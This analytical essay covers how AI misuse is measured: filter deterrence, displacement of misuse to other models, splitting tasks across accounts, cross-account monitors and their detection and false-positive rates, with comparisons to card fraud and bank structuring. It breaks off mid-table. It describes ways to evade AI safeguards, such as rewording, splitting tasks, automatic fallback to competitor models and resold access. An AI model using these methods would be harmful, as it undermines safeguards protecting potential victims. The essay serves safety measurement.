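Suppose 1,000 people would each misuse a service once if it had no filter. They all know the filter's sensitivity, and the share who still try equals 1 minus that sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 10%, 900 people try, the filter stops 90 of them and 810 get through. With a sensitivity of 90%, only 100 people try. The filter again stops 90, but only 10 get through.

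The general formulas are:

interventions = 1,000 × (1 − sensitivity) × sensitivity

attempts that get through = 1,000 × (1 − sensitivity)²

| Sensitivity | People who try | Interventions | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| 30% | 700 | 210 | 490 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 70% | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Interventions rise until sensitivity reaches 50% and then fall, because any further improvement deters so many people that the filter catches fewer overall. A company would see its interventions drop from 250 to 90 whether its filter's sensitivity improved from 50% to 90% or deteriorated from 50% to 10%.

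An analyst who knows the filter's sensitivity can tell which of the two happened. Dividing 90 interventions by 10% gives 900 attempts, and dividing by 90% gives 100. The result is the correct number of misuse attempts on the service, but it leaves out everyone who stayed away. To recover the original 1,000, the analyst also has to know how strongly people respond to the filter, which the model assumes.

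In reality, people respond to the risk they perceive. A newcomer may never have heard of the filter, while a well-publicised wave of bans could deter people from using a service with a poor filter. The response may also be weaker than the model assumes. If the share who try is 1 minus 0.4 times the sensitivity, a filter with 10% sensitivity intervenes 96 times and one with 90% sensitivity intervenes 576 times, so a higher count goes with a better filter. Under rules of this form, the count falls at high sensitivities only if a perfect filter would deter more than half of the people who want to misuse the service.

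The people who stay away may still get what they want elsewhere. The next table shows the total number of people who succeed, either on this service or on another one with no filter.

| Share of those who stay away that succeed elsewhere | Total successes, 10% sensitivity | Total successes, 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 10 |
| A quarter | 835 | 235 |
| All | 910 | 910 |

With no displacement, the better filter prevents almost all misuse. With complete displacement, both filters stop only the 90 people they block, and even those 90 could try again elsewhere. The company's figures are the same in all three rows.

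### Where misuse can move

Criminologists usually distinguish five kinds of displacement, and each has a likely equivalent in AI misuse:

- Place: burglars move to the next neighbourhood. An AI user can switch to another company's model or download an open-weight one.
- Time: thieves wait until the patrol has gone home. An attacker can wait for a company to relax a filter.
- Method: a burglar who can't pick the new lock breaks a window. An AI user can reword a request, or split a task into pieces that look harmless.
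- Target: robbers leave the bank alone and try a petrol station. A hacker who can't get help against a well-defended product can attack an older one.
- Offence: a car thief takes up shoplifting. Somebody who can't get malware from a model can ask it for phishing emails instead.

Some of these moves can raise a company's count instead of lowering it. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Banning that pool too would add thousands more to the count, even though the same operation ran both pools.

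A control can also reduce crime that it doesn't cover, an effect criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Offenders rarely know exactly where a camera's view ends, so they may avoid the whole street. Similarly, someone who loses an account over malware may assume that the company checks just as closely for fraud, or that its competitors do. If so, a filter for one kind of misuse lowers the counts of other kinds, and the counts at other companies.

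### What crime prevention studies found

The best-known review of displacement, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), covers situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. AI filters are closer to these than to longer prison sentences or programmes for young offenders.

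According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, Guerette and Bowers started from more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 checked in some way for displacement or diffusion. Most of the 102 checked more than one kind of movement, which gave 574 observations. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation was consistent with either effect. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%, so at least 47% showed neither.

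The 26% is the share of checks in which some crime appeared to move, however much, not the share of crime that moved. Guerette and Bowers had enough data to estimate the size of the displacement in only 13 studies. In those, displacement was on average smaller than the reduction in crime that the measure achieved.

Researchers typically estimate displacement by comparing three areas: the one with the new measure, a surrounding zone into which crime might move, and a similar area further away. Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 120 in the first area, rise from 100 to 110 in the surrounding zone, and stay the same in the distant one. The measure then prevented 80 burglaries in the first area and displaced about 10, for a net reduction of 70. If burglaries in the surrounding zone had instead fallen to 90, the net reduction would have been 90, with the extra 10 due to diffusion, the spread of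 the measure's benefits to nearby areas.

This method can find displacement only where researchers look. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), for instance, examined whether police operations moved crime into nearby areas, so it would have missed an offender who drove across the city instead. A later systematic review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, partly addressed this problem by examining measures that covered medium-sized or large areas. It identified 43 quasi-experimental studies, which compare areas without assigning the measure at random, and pooled 20 of them in a meta-analysis. Overall, it did not find displacement to be common either.

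Both reviews are decent evidence that crime doesn't always move somewhere else. They are weaker evidence about whether offenders switch to a different crime or method, which a comparison of areas can miss. A burglar who turns to online fraud makes both the treated street and the streets around it safer, so the change would look like a success.

### Chip cards and online fraud

In payment card fraud, criminals changed methods, and banks recorded the losses from both the old method and the new one. Criminals used to copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a counterfeit. A chip is much harder to copy, and a PIN makes a stolen card harder to use. Neither stops somebody from typing a stolen card number into a website, which the industry calls card-not-present fraud.

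The UK made chip and PIN mandatory in 2005. The losses below are on UK-issued cards. The figures up to 2010 come from the trade publications Electronic Payments International and PYMNTS, and those for 2017 come from King (2019), *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Card not present |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £129.7 million | £150.8 million |
| 2006 | £98.6 million | £212.7 million |
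| 2008 | £169.8 million | £328.4 million |
| 2010 | £47.6 million | £226.9 million |
| 2017 | £24.2 million | £409.4 million |

From 2004 to 2017, counterfeit losses fell by 81% while card-not-present losses almost tripled. King thinks fraudsters naturally shifted to the kind of fraud that chips don't prevent. But he also attributes the rise to people buying far more online and by phone, which would have increased losses even at a constant rate of fraud.

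The years in between don't fit a simple move from one method to the other. From 2004 to 2006, counterfeit losses fell by £31 million and card-not-present losses rose by £62 million, so even if all the lost counterfeit income had moved online, it would explain only half the rise. Some of the rest may have come from thieves who could no longer use stolen cards. Both kinds of fraud rose over the next two years, and both fell from 2008 to 2010, when card-not-present losses should have risen if counterfeiters had simply moved online. After 2010, card-not-present losses did rise, by £182.5 million, but counterfeit losses fell by only another £23.4 million.

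Geography explains the second peak in counterfeiting better. According to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, fraud in 2008 was concentrated online and abroad, where chip and PIN offered no protection. Criminals could still copy the stripe of a British card and use the copy in a country whose shops didn't read chips. King suggests that this became harder as other countries, above all the United States, adopted chips. Australia had the same problem at home because its shops switched to chips before its cash machines did. Counterfeit fraud continued at the machines until they switched too, at the end of 2016.

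On figures from APACS, then the industry's payments association, the growth of online shopping is more than enough to account for the whole British rise in card-not-present losses. Those losses rose by 243% from 2001 to 2008, while online shopping rose by 524%, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion. Losses multiplied by 3.4 and online shopping by 6.2, so losses per pound spent online fell by about 45%.

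This analysis has two problems. First, card-not-present losses include phone and mail orders, which made up more of remote shopping in 2001 than in 2008. Total remote spending must therefore have grown more slowly than online spending, so the fraud rate fell by less than 45%. Second, the rate might have fallen further without chip cards, because shops and banks were also improving their online security. In 2008, losses came to about 0.8% of online spending. If they would have been 0.5% without chip cards, about £122 million of that year's £328 million was due to displacement. APACS's figures can't rule this out, because they don't show what losses would have been otherwise.

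The United States switched to chip cards later, from 2015. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, measured debit card fraud as a share of spending, which removes the effect of growth in online shopping. On the largest networks, including Visa and Mastercard, the rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in the two years before the switch, and by less than 2 basis points in the two years after 2015. The value of card-not-present purchases on these networks grew fivefold from 2011 to 2021, so most of the increase in losses came from higher spending.

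But the US experience doesn't show that fraudsters are reluctant to move, because many had no need to. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the rate of counterfeit fraud on the same networks didn't fall after chips were introduced. Criminals could still use the magnetic stripe, and many shops didn't ask for a PIN. American companies had also adopted better protection against online fraud by the time they introduced chips, which made switching to it less attractive.

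King had earlier found signs of the British pattern in the US. Between 2015 and 2016, the fraud rate across all cards fell from 12.2 to 9.3 basis points for in-person payments and rose from 15.5 to 18.7 for remote payments. King and Hayashi could both be right, because King's data include credit cards and cover a single year of change, while Hayashi's cover debit cards over a decade.

The card figures make it very likely that some fraud was displaced, especially in Britain's first years with chip and PIN and across borders, but unlikely that displacement caused most of the long rise in online fraud. An auditor who saw only the counterfeit figures would have missed all of this, and an AI company that sees only the requests its own filters block has the same limited view.

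### No reported misuse on the strongest models

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic found misuse on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but, apart from one distillation case, none on the more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic says safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. At least six explanations fit the finding of so few cases on these models, so it does not prove that the safeguards work.

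The filters may have blocked attackers who tried to misuse Fable. Because Opus 4.8 can answer requests flagged on Fable, an attack that began on Fable could be recorded as misuse of Opus. Or attackers may have expected to be blocked and given up on misuse altogether, which would be full deterrence.

They may also have gone elsewhere, and there is direct evidence that one group did. Zhipu, a Chinese AI laboratory, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills to train its own model. Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, explicitly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. But Zhipu was trying to copy a model, and groups with other aims, such as ransomware gangs, may choose differently.

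A simpler explanation is that Fable had little time to attract misuse. It launched in June and was offline for most of that month, so it was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months to August that the report covers. The general public can't use Mythos 5 at all. Price may also have deterred misuse, since Fable cost twice as much as the Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But price matters less to people who use stolen API keys, and one hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on them.

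The last possibility is that attackers misused Fable and Anthropic didn't find out, or hadn't finished investigating by August. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, so it might have left out a case it had found.

Fable's short availability alone could explain why none of the published cases involved it. Suppose Anthropic had published 30 cases, Fable was available for a quarter of the period, and it would have attracted 5% of misuse during that time with no special safeguards. The expected number of Fable cases would be 30 × 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.4, and the chance of seeing none would be 69%. If Fable would have attracted 40% of misuse, the expected number would be 3 and the chance of seeing none only 4%. So the absence of cases is evidence about the safeguards only if attackers would otherwise have used Fable heavily. Judging that requires traffic figures that Anthropic hasn't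 published alongside its cases.

Other data could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The filters blocked attempts | Accounts that Anthropic banned for misuse of other models also have blocked requests on Fable |
| Displacement | The same people send similar requests to Opus or another company's model soon after a block |
| Deterrence | Attempts fall on Fable without rising on other models or at other companies |
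| Short exposure | Cases appear on Fable as months pass, although its filters and price stay the same |
| High price | Cases appear after a price cut, or mainly on accounts with stolen keys |
| Undetected misuse | A close check of unflagged Fable sessions, chosen at random, finds misuse |

Anthropic could also use the criminologists' three areas. When it strengthens the filter on one model, that model is the treated area, Anthropic's other models are the surrounding zone, and requests on an unrelated harmful subject can serve as the distant comparison. Anthropic has already made one change that would help, relaxing the cyber filters when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. If attackers had been avoiding Fable because of its filters, more of them should have tried it that autumn, whereas the change should have made little difference to those who found it too expensive.

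The hardest part of such a study is following people to other companies. One of Anthropic's biology cases, discovered in May before Fable's launch, involved a platform that gave virologists covert access to American models. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Before release, the developers tested this fallback with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Anthropic knows this by luck, because the developers used Claude to write much of the code. With this fallback, Anthropic's filter should record fewer blocks from these customers, even though they still get their answers.

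In another case, a researcher was planning experiments to adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. Anthropic's biology filters confined this person to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, its weakest class of models, with which the researcher exchanged thousands of messages. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, so the misuse continued on weaker models but was much less useful to the researcher.

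### Open models and resold access

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI models plan and carry out the steps of a break-in. Security testers originally built such tools to probe their clients' defences.

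Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the attackers' low costs largely to the wide availability of these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." Requests to an open model on a private computer appear in no company's records, but requests through a reseller still reach the company that runs the model, usually under a false name or a stolen key, and its filters can still flag them. If attackers move from their own accounts to resellers, the company may see as much misuse as before but attribute it to the wrong customers.

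The NCSC's account shows that attackers use alternatives to monitored services, but not that filters are the reason. Some may have chosen an open model because it was cheap or came with their framework. An attack counts as displaced only if the attacker would otherwise have carried it out with a monitored model. The timing is also weak evidence of displacement, since the rise began in the same month that Anthropic relaxed its cyber filters on Fable, and better frameworks could explain the rise without any change in filters.

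The rise is also an imperfect measure of how many attacks there were. The NCSC describes the frameworks as noisy, so defenders notice them easily, and organisations may now report as AI-assisted what they used to record as ordinary scanning. The agency considers it possible that future frameworks will be quieter, in which case the number of recorded attacks could fall while the real number rises.

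### Whether AI misuse moves more easily than street crime

AI filters probably cause more displacement than locks and cameras do. A burglar who changes neighbourhood has to travel, learn which houses stand empty and find a new escape route, whereas an AI user can often switch models by changing a line in a settings file. The virologists' platform switched automatically for each request. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind it, the operator was back within days.

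Alternatives are also becoming easier to find. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services. It also describes open-weight models that approach the cyber abilities of those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much street crime is opportunistic, and a thief who finds a car locked may give up. The groups in threat reports are mostly professionals with a specific goal, such as stealing a database, and they still have that goal after losing access to one model.

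However, switching to a worse tool is a real setback when the task is hard. A car thief who moves to the next street will find cars that are about as good, but an open model may not be able to do what Fable can. In an independent evaluation discussed in Lawfare, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Some criminals evidently value the difference. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report already had keys to several other models but still tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all without success.

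Buying access on the black market is also risky. Another group claimed to sell discounted access to Claude, but gave its customers a different model and stole their passwords. Buyers who have been cheated this way may decide not to try another seller.

Displacement also depends on who most would-be misusers are. Threat reports describe persistent groups, partly because persistence makes a case interesting. For each such group, there may be hundreds of people who ask for malware out of curiosity or spite and lose interest after a refusal. If so, most people who are blocked give up, but most of the serious harm moves elsewhere. A study would therefore find much more displacement by counting damage than by counting people.

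On balance, displacement among determined users probably does exceed what the crime prevention reviews found, at least for tasks that open models do well. For harder tasks, the number of people who switch matters less than what they can achieve afterwards. Among people whom a filter stops:

share of harm prevented = 1 − share who switch × success with the substitute relative to the original

Suppose 80% of blocked users switch to a substitute and the rest give up. If they want phishing emails and the substitute works 95% as well, the filter prevents only 24% of the harm. If they want an exploit for an unknown flaw and the substitute works 30% as well, it prevents 76%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a filter can prevent much more harm from one kind of misuse than from another, even when the same share of users give up.

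The second figure is also likely to shrink. Kimi 2.5 came out in late January 2026, only about two months after Opus 4.5. If the next open model raises the relative success on exploits from 30% to 80%, and just as many people switch, the filter would prevent 36% of the harm instead of 76%, while the number of blocks the company publishes could stay the same.

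## Tasks split across requests and accounts

Someone can also stay on a monitored service and split one task across many requests, sessions or accounts. Each piece may be harmless by itself and common among ordinary users, so a filter that checks requests one at a time can correctly pass every piece. Whether the operation appears in the company's figures, and how many times, depends largely on what unit the company counts.

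### One operation, several totals

Suppose a group uses 60 accounts for a single task, with five sessions per account and ten requests per session, for a total of 300 sessions and 3,000 requests. The table shows how many interventions the company could count in three situations. In the last column, everything the closed accounts did counts as part of the violation.

| Unit of count | The filter passes every request | The filter blocks one request | Investigators link the accounts and close them all |
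|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Sessions | 0 | 1 | 300 |
| Accounts | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Operations | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The group sends the same requests in all three cases. The number of operations stays at zero in the middle column because nobody at the company knows that the blocked request was part of one. If the company couldn't link accounts in one half-year but could in the next, its bans for this group would rise from 0 to 60, and a reader might mistake the increase for a new wave of misuse.

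Operations are the natural unit for counting split tasks, but a count of them can't be turned into a rate. A company knows how many requests, sessions and accounts it has in total, but it has no total for operations because nobody groups legitimate use into operations.

In practice, attacks and user IDs can outnumber the people behind them by just as much. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which six people attacked a monitoring system for two months. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

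The number of requests per operation and per account also varies too much to estimate one count from another. Of the three distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, MiniMax's involved over 13 million exchanges, almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek's, which involved over 150,000. According to Anthropic's September threat report, Moonshot later sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

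Moonshot's requests are hard to count in any unit. The company passed its own customers' questions to Claude, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Most of these customers had presumably done nothing wrong. The traffic can be counted as one operation, 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or 300,000 mostly ordinary requests.

### Monitoring across accounts

A standard monitor reads one conversation at a time. In tests by Brown and colleagues, it caught distributed attacks, which spread one task over several accounts, only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. The researchers then built a monitor that compares accounts. It gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups similar conversations from different users. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads several conversations from that group together.

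The next table compares the two monitors. Each cell shows the share of operations caught, followed by the false positive rate per conversation.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor that compares accounts | Single-session monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% caught, 2.35–3.09% false positives | 75.0% caught, 2.72% false positives |
| 100 | 65.8% caught, 1.47% false positives | 55% caught, 1.47% false positives |
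| 100, with more sensitive settings | 85.0% caught, 4.30% false positives | 85.0% caught, 9.01% false positives |

At the 4.30% setting, the monitor that compares accounts also caught operations about 30% earlier, after 25.4 harmful steps instead of 37.2. In these figures, a missed operation counts as caught at the end, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer operations.

Brown and colleagues conclude that the advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows. Their table can't show by how much, because its rows use different false positive rates. The new monitor caught about 85% of operations at a false positive rate of around 3% when there were 10 ordinary conversations per harmful one, but it needed a rate of 4.30% when there were 100.

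The researchers simulated all of this traffic by mixing their attacks into recorded conversations with coding and web assistants. They used exercises from hacking contests in place of real misuse and ran both monitors on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. A newer model might do better in either role, though it still couldn't compare conversations it was never given together.

The two percentages in each cell use different units, which makes the monitors look better than they are. An operation counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, whereas the false positive rate is per conversation. Even a system that refused 4.3% of conversations at random would catch an operation with twenty conversations 58% of the time.

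False positives would also dominate a published count of refusals. One of the simulations included 27,200 ordinary conversations and 272 harmful ones. With a false positive rate of 4.30%, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 1,170 of the ordinary conversations. Even if it also refused all 272 harmful ones, only 19% of its refusals would be correct.

Whether a monitor "caught" something also depends on timing. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) scored monitors on about 6,200 synthetic conversations, some of which split a harmful task into parts. They measured how much harm each monitor found when it could flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. They avoided the F1 score, a common summary of precision and recall, because it changes with the share of harmful examples, which a benchmark's designers choose.

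Most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the conversations with split tasks. When a flag counted only if it fell between the model's first harmful step and the completion of the task, the range was 14% to 50%, almost entirely because monitors flagged the conversation too early. An early flag may protect people, but it leaves a reviewer with little evidence, so the same conversation could be recorded as a confirmed case at one company and a false positive at another. Monitors also often flagged conversations in which the model refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues score these flags as mistakes because no harm followed, but a company that counts attempts would score them as correct.

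Their benchmark tests single conversations, so it can't show how well a monitor links accounts. Khilar (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* by adding a simulated distillation campaign with 50 accounts to real chat logs from WildChat. On 17 weeks of logs that weren't used to design it, the monitor detected the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, almost all the accounts in the groups it flagged belonged to the campaign, but those groups contained only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A company that banned only those accounts would record between 6 and 16 bans for a campaign of 50.

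Ordinary users also act in coordinated ways. Students with the same deadline ask about the same problems, and a firm's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. When Khilar had 3 or 10 accounts work through a standard math test, as a customer comparing models might, the monitor fired in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Coordination among ordinary users also doubled between two periods of the same log, so the number of flagged groups could change even if misuse did not.

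The 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts under observation, which is far higher than is realistic. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

### How many actors

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service's own records can be identical whether or not several accounts serve one actor. So if a company closes 60 accounts and has no other evidence, anywhere from one to 60 actors may have been behind them. To say that it stopped "60 attackers" or "one network", the company has to assume which accounts belong to the same actor.

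Many operators leave evidence that links their accounts. Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it traced Moonshot's through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. A company's count of operations therefore overrepresents careless groups, because a careful group looks like unrelated accounts or goes undetected.

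Linking accounts can also group separate actors together. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories bought access from the same resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. An investigator who treated those accounts as one actor would count too few actors.

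Identity verification would help most directly, because it ties accounts to a person or firm. Anthropic has tightened its checks on education, security research and startup accounts, which fraudsters exploited most often. Such checks can still miss linked accounts, because people can use stolen identities and one operation can employ several people who each verify honestly. Verification also requires ordinary users to give up some privacy.

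Victims can report connections that no conversation shows. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. The studio told users that everyone on the service was human, but at least 25,000 of them exchanged messages with these characters. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and no exchange showed the deception or the payments. A user who had paid for the app would know about both, and complaints that named the same company behind several apps could link those apps.

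The studio also used other companies' models to suggest replies and make pictures. If three AI companies had each found their part and reported one case, adding their reports would count one operation as three. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies, which lets them remove such duplicates. Shared records also let companies match cases across their lists to estimate how many cases nobody found.

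Even partial information from outside can help a monitor find most of the accounts in a campaign. When Khilar gave the monitor the accounts that made up 30% of a campaign, it recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group. The test was easier than real conditions because it used the campaign's true size and alarm thresholds that a real company couldn't set in advance.

### Split deposits

Banks have dealt with split transactions for decades. In the United States, a bank must report cash deposits or withdrawals by or for one person that total more than $10,000 in a business day. Two deposits of $6,000 on the same day therefore produce one report for $12,000. The rule doesn't add up deposits made on different days, and some customers split their money to stay under the threshold.

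Congress responded by making the splitting itself an offence, called structuring. As FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, defines it, structuring can involve one person or several, at one bank or several, on one day or many, as long as they intend to avoid the report. The money can come from a legal business. A conviction for structuring therefore proves that somebody evaded a report, but not that they laundered money.

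Banks can't see why customers make transactions, so they report patterns of transactions. They must file a suspicious activity report when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect structuring (splitting transactions to evade reporting requirements) that involves at least $5,000. FinCEN made clear in October 2025 that deposits just under $10,000 aren't enough on their own to require a report, since a busy restaurant might take in about that much every day. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* notes that a senior Treasury official called the effort spent reporting such data on legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

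In a letter to FinCEN, two chairmen from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) put the 2025 totals at about 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. Neither number measures laundering, because most people who deposit large sums of cash do so lawfully, and a suspicious activity report records only a bank's suspicion. EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026) reports a total of over $8 billion from five years of filings, but FinCEN says those filings can include lawful activity and do not verify crimes or losses.

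Repeat reports also add to the count. Under FinCEN's optional timetable for continuing activity, a bank files its first report 30 days after it notices the pattern, the next on day 150, and another every 90 days after that. One customer who keeps splitting deposits for a year can account for four reports.

The letter also reports that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of cash reports, and that about 4% of suspicious activity reports led to follow-up inquiries. The second figure comes from a banking industry study published in 2018. The letter argues for fewer reports, so its writers had reason to choose low numbers. The 4% figure also doesn't measure the precision of the reports, because investigators may ignore a correct report when they are busy, or follow up a wrong one.

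The choice of unit also matters in reports about human smuggling. *Fincen data shows how banks spot human smuggling* (Pape, 2026) found that banks and similar institutions filed about 3% of the reports but accounted for 61% of the dollars, roughly $3 billion. Their average report covered about 50 times as much money as the average report from other filers. Someone looking for smugglers' money would therefore start with banks if they counted dollars, but look mainly elsewhere if they counted reports.

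The $10,000 cash reporting threshold has stayed the same for over fifty years, so inflation has brought more ordinary transactions above it. Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML* that Congress was pressing FinCEN to raise the threshold. If FinCEN does, cash reports will fall sharply, even if launderers move as much money as before.

An AI company could forbid users to coordinate accounts to get around its filters, whatever they ask for, much as the law forbids structuring, which is splitting up transactions to avoid bank reporting rules. The company could then close the accounts without proving what the task was. Like banks, it would need evidence that the users meant to evade the filters, or it would also ban classes of students and firms testing models. It would have to report these bans separately from bans for misuse, because some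 people try to evade filters for harmless reasons.

### Several offences in one incident

When a man breaks into a house, beats the owner and steals the owner's car, police statisticians have to decide how many offences to count. Under the hierarchy rule in the FBI's old summary system, retired in 2021, police counted only the most serious offence in an incident. The replacement system records up to ten offences per incident, but the FBI still converts the new records using the old rule to keep long-run trends comparable.

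The old rules also used different units for different crimes. If a man assaulted five people in a bar, the police counted five assaults, one per victim. If he robbed all five at once, they counted one robbery, because the unit for robbery was the "distinct operation". For the dating apps, counting by victim could give as many as 25,000 frauds, and counting by operation would give one. Either rule is defensible, but a total that mixed the two would mean very little.

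Repeated offences against the same person can also make estimates unstable, especially in surveys. In the survey for England and Wales, each respondent represents about 1,560 adults. A single respondent whose partner assaulted her 60 times in a year would add about 94,000 assaults to the national estimate. If the next year's sample included nobody like her, violence would appear to fall.

For many years the survey therefore counted at most five incidents in a series of similar ones, a limit that would reduce her contribution to about 8,000. It now sets the limit separately for each type of crime. A limit makes the trend steadier, but it hides much of the violence against the people who suffer most. Statisticians partly make up for this by publishing the share of people who were victims at least once, which doesn't depend on the limit.

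AI companies could likewise publish counts of both exchanges and the actors behind them, and the two would clearly differ for large operations. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba's distillation campaign and over 23 million from Moonshot's. If Alibaba alone had stopped, the number of exchanges from these two campaigns would have fallen by about 87%, while the number of laboratories would have fallen from two to one.

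## Estimating prevalence from random samples

Whether a company counts exchanges, accounts or operations, its totals contain only what it found. A random sample of all activity can also contain what the company missed. Suppose a company draws 10,000 sessions by lottery from everything its users did, and reviewers judge each one without knowing whether the filter flagged it. The estimate is then a simple fraction:

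estimated prevalence = sessions judged to be misuse ÷ sessions reviewed

If 1% of all sessions are misuse, about 100 of the 10,000 sampled sessions will be misuse, whether the filter catches nearly all misuse or hardly any. If the company lowers its filter's threshold or hires more people to check flags, the expected estimate stays the same unless users change what they do. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the estimated prevalence and n is the number of sessions reviewed. For an estimate of 1% from 10,000 sessions, the margin is about 0.2 percentage points.

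The same sample can test the filter. If the filter had flagged 60 of the 100 misuse sessions, its sensitivity would be about 60%. Even a sample of only unflagged sessions would help estimate how many cases the filter missed. On the service with 10 million sessions and 900 confirmed cases, the filter might have missed 100, 900 or 8,100 others. If it had missed 8,100, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions would contain about eight of them, and the chance of finding none would be 0.03%. If it had missed 900, that chance would be 40%. Finding none would therefore nearly rule out 8,100 missed cases, but it couldn't distinguish between 100 and 900.

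### Sampled prevalence at Meta and YouTube

Social media companies have published prevalence estimates based on samples for years. According to *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019), Meta samples views of posts because it wants to know how often people come across harmful content. A post seen a million times is therefore a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. The share of views that go to harmful posts can differ greatly from the share of posts that are harmful. If 10 posts in 1,000 break the rules and get 10 views each, while the other 990 get 1,000 views each, prevalence is 1% of posts but only about 0.01% of views.

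The sample includes posts that Meta found too late, posts that its reviewers wrongly left up, and posts that nobody ever reported. Meta's removal figures can't include all of these. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports that Meta's systems, not users, had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. This is a share of removals, so it could be 97% even if Meta left most hate speech up. The company acknowledges that the rate doesn't show what Meta misses, and calls prevalence its most important metric.

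Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook, and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes both increases to real-world events. It also estimates precision by sampling the content it has removed. Precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, with a third settling any disagreement.

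Outsiders can check such figures to some extent. Meta (2022) published an audit that found the company's metrics for the last quarter of 2021, including prevalence, were fairly stated under specified criteria.

YouTube, which Google owns, estimates a "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Google paid the statistician Arnold Barnett to assess the method. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes how a classifier scores each video and YouTube sorts the views into five groups: four ranges of score, and one for videos that have no score yet. It then draws a separate random sample from each group, a technique called stratified sampling. Groups with more violations get more than their share of the reviews, because that is where the estimate is least certain. Barnett's invented example has 4,000 reviews in a day:

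| Group | Share of all views | Share of these views that break the rules | Views reviewed |
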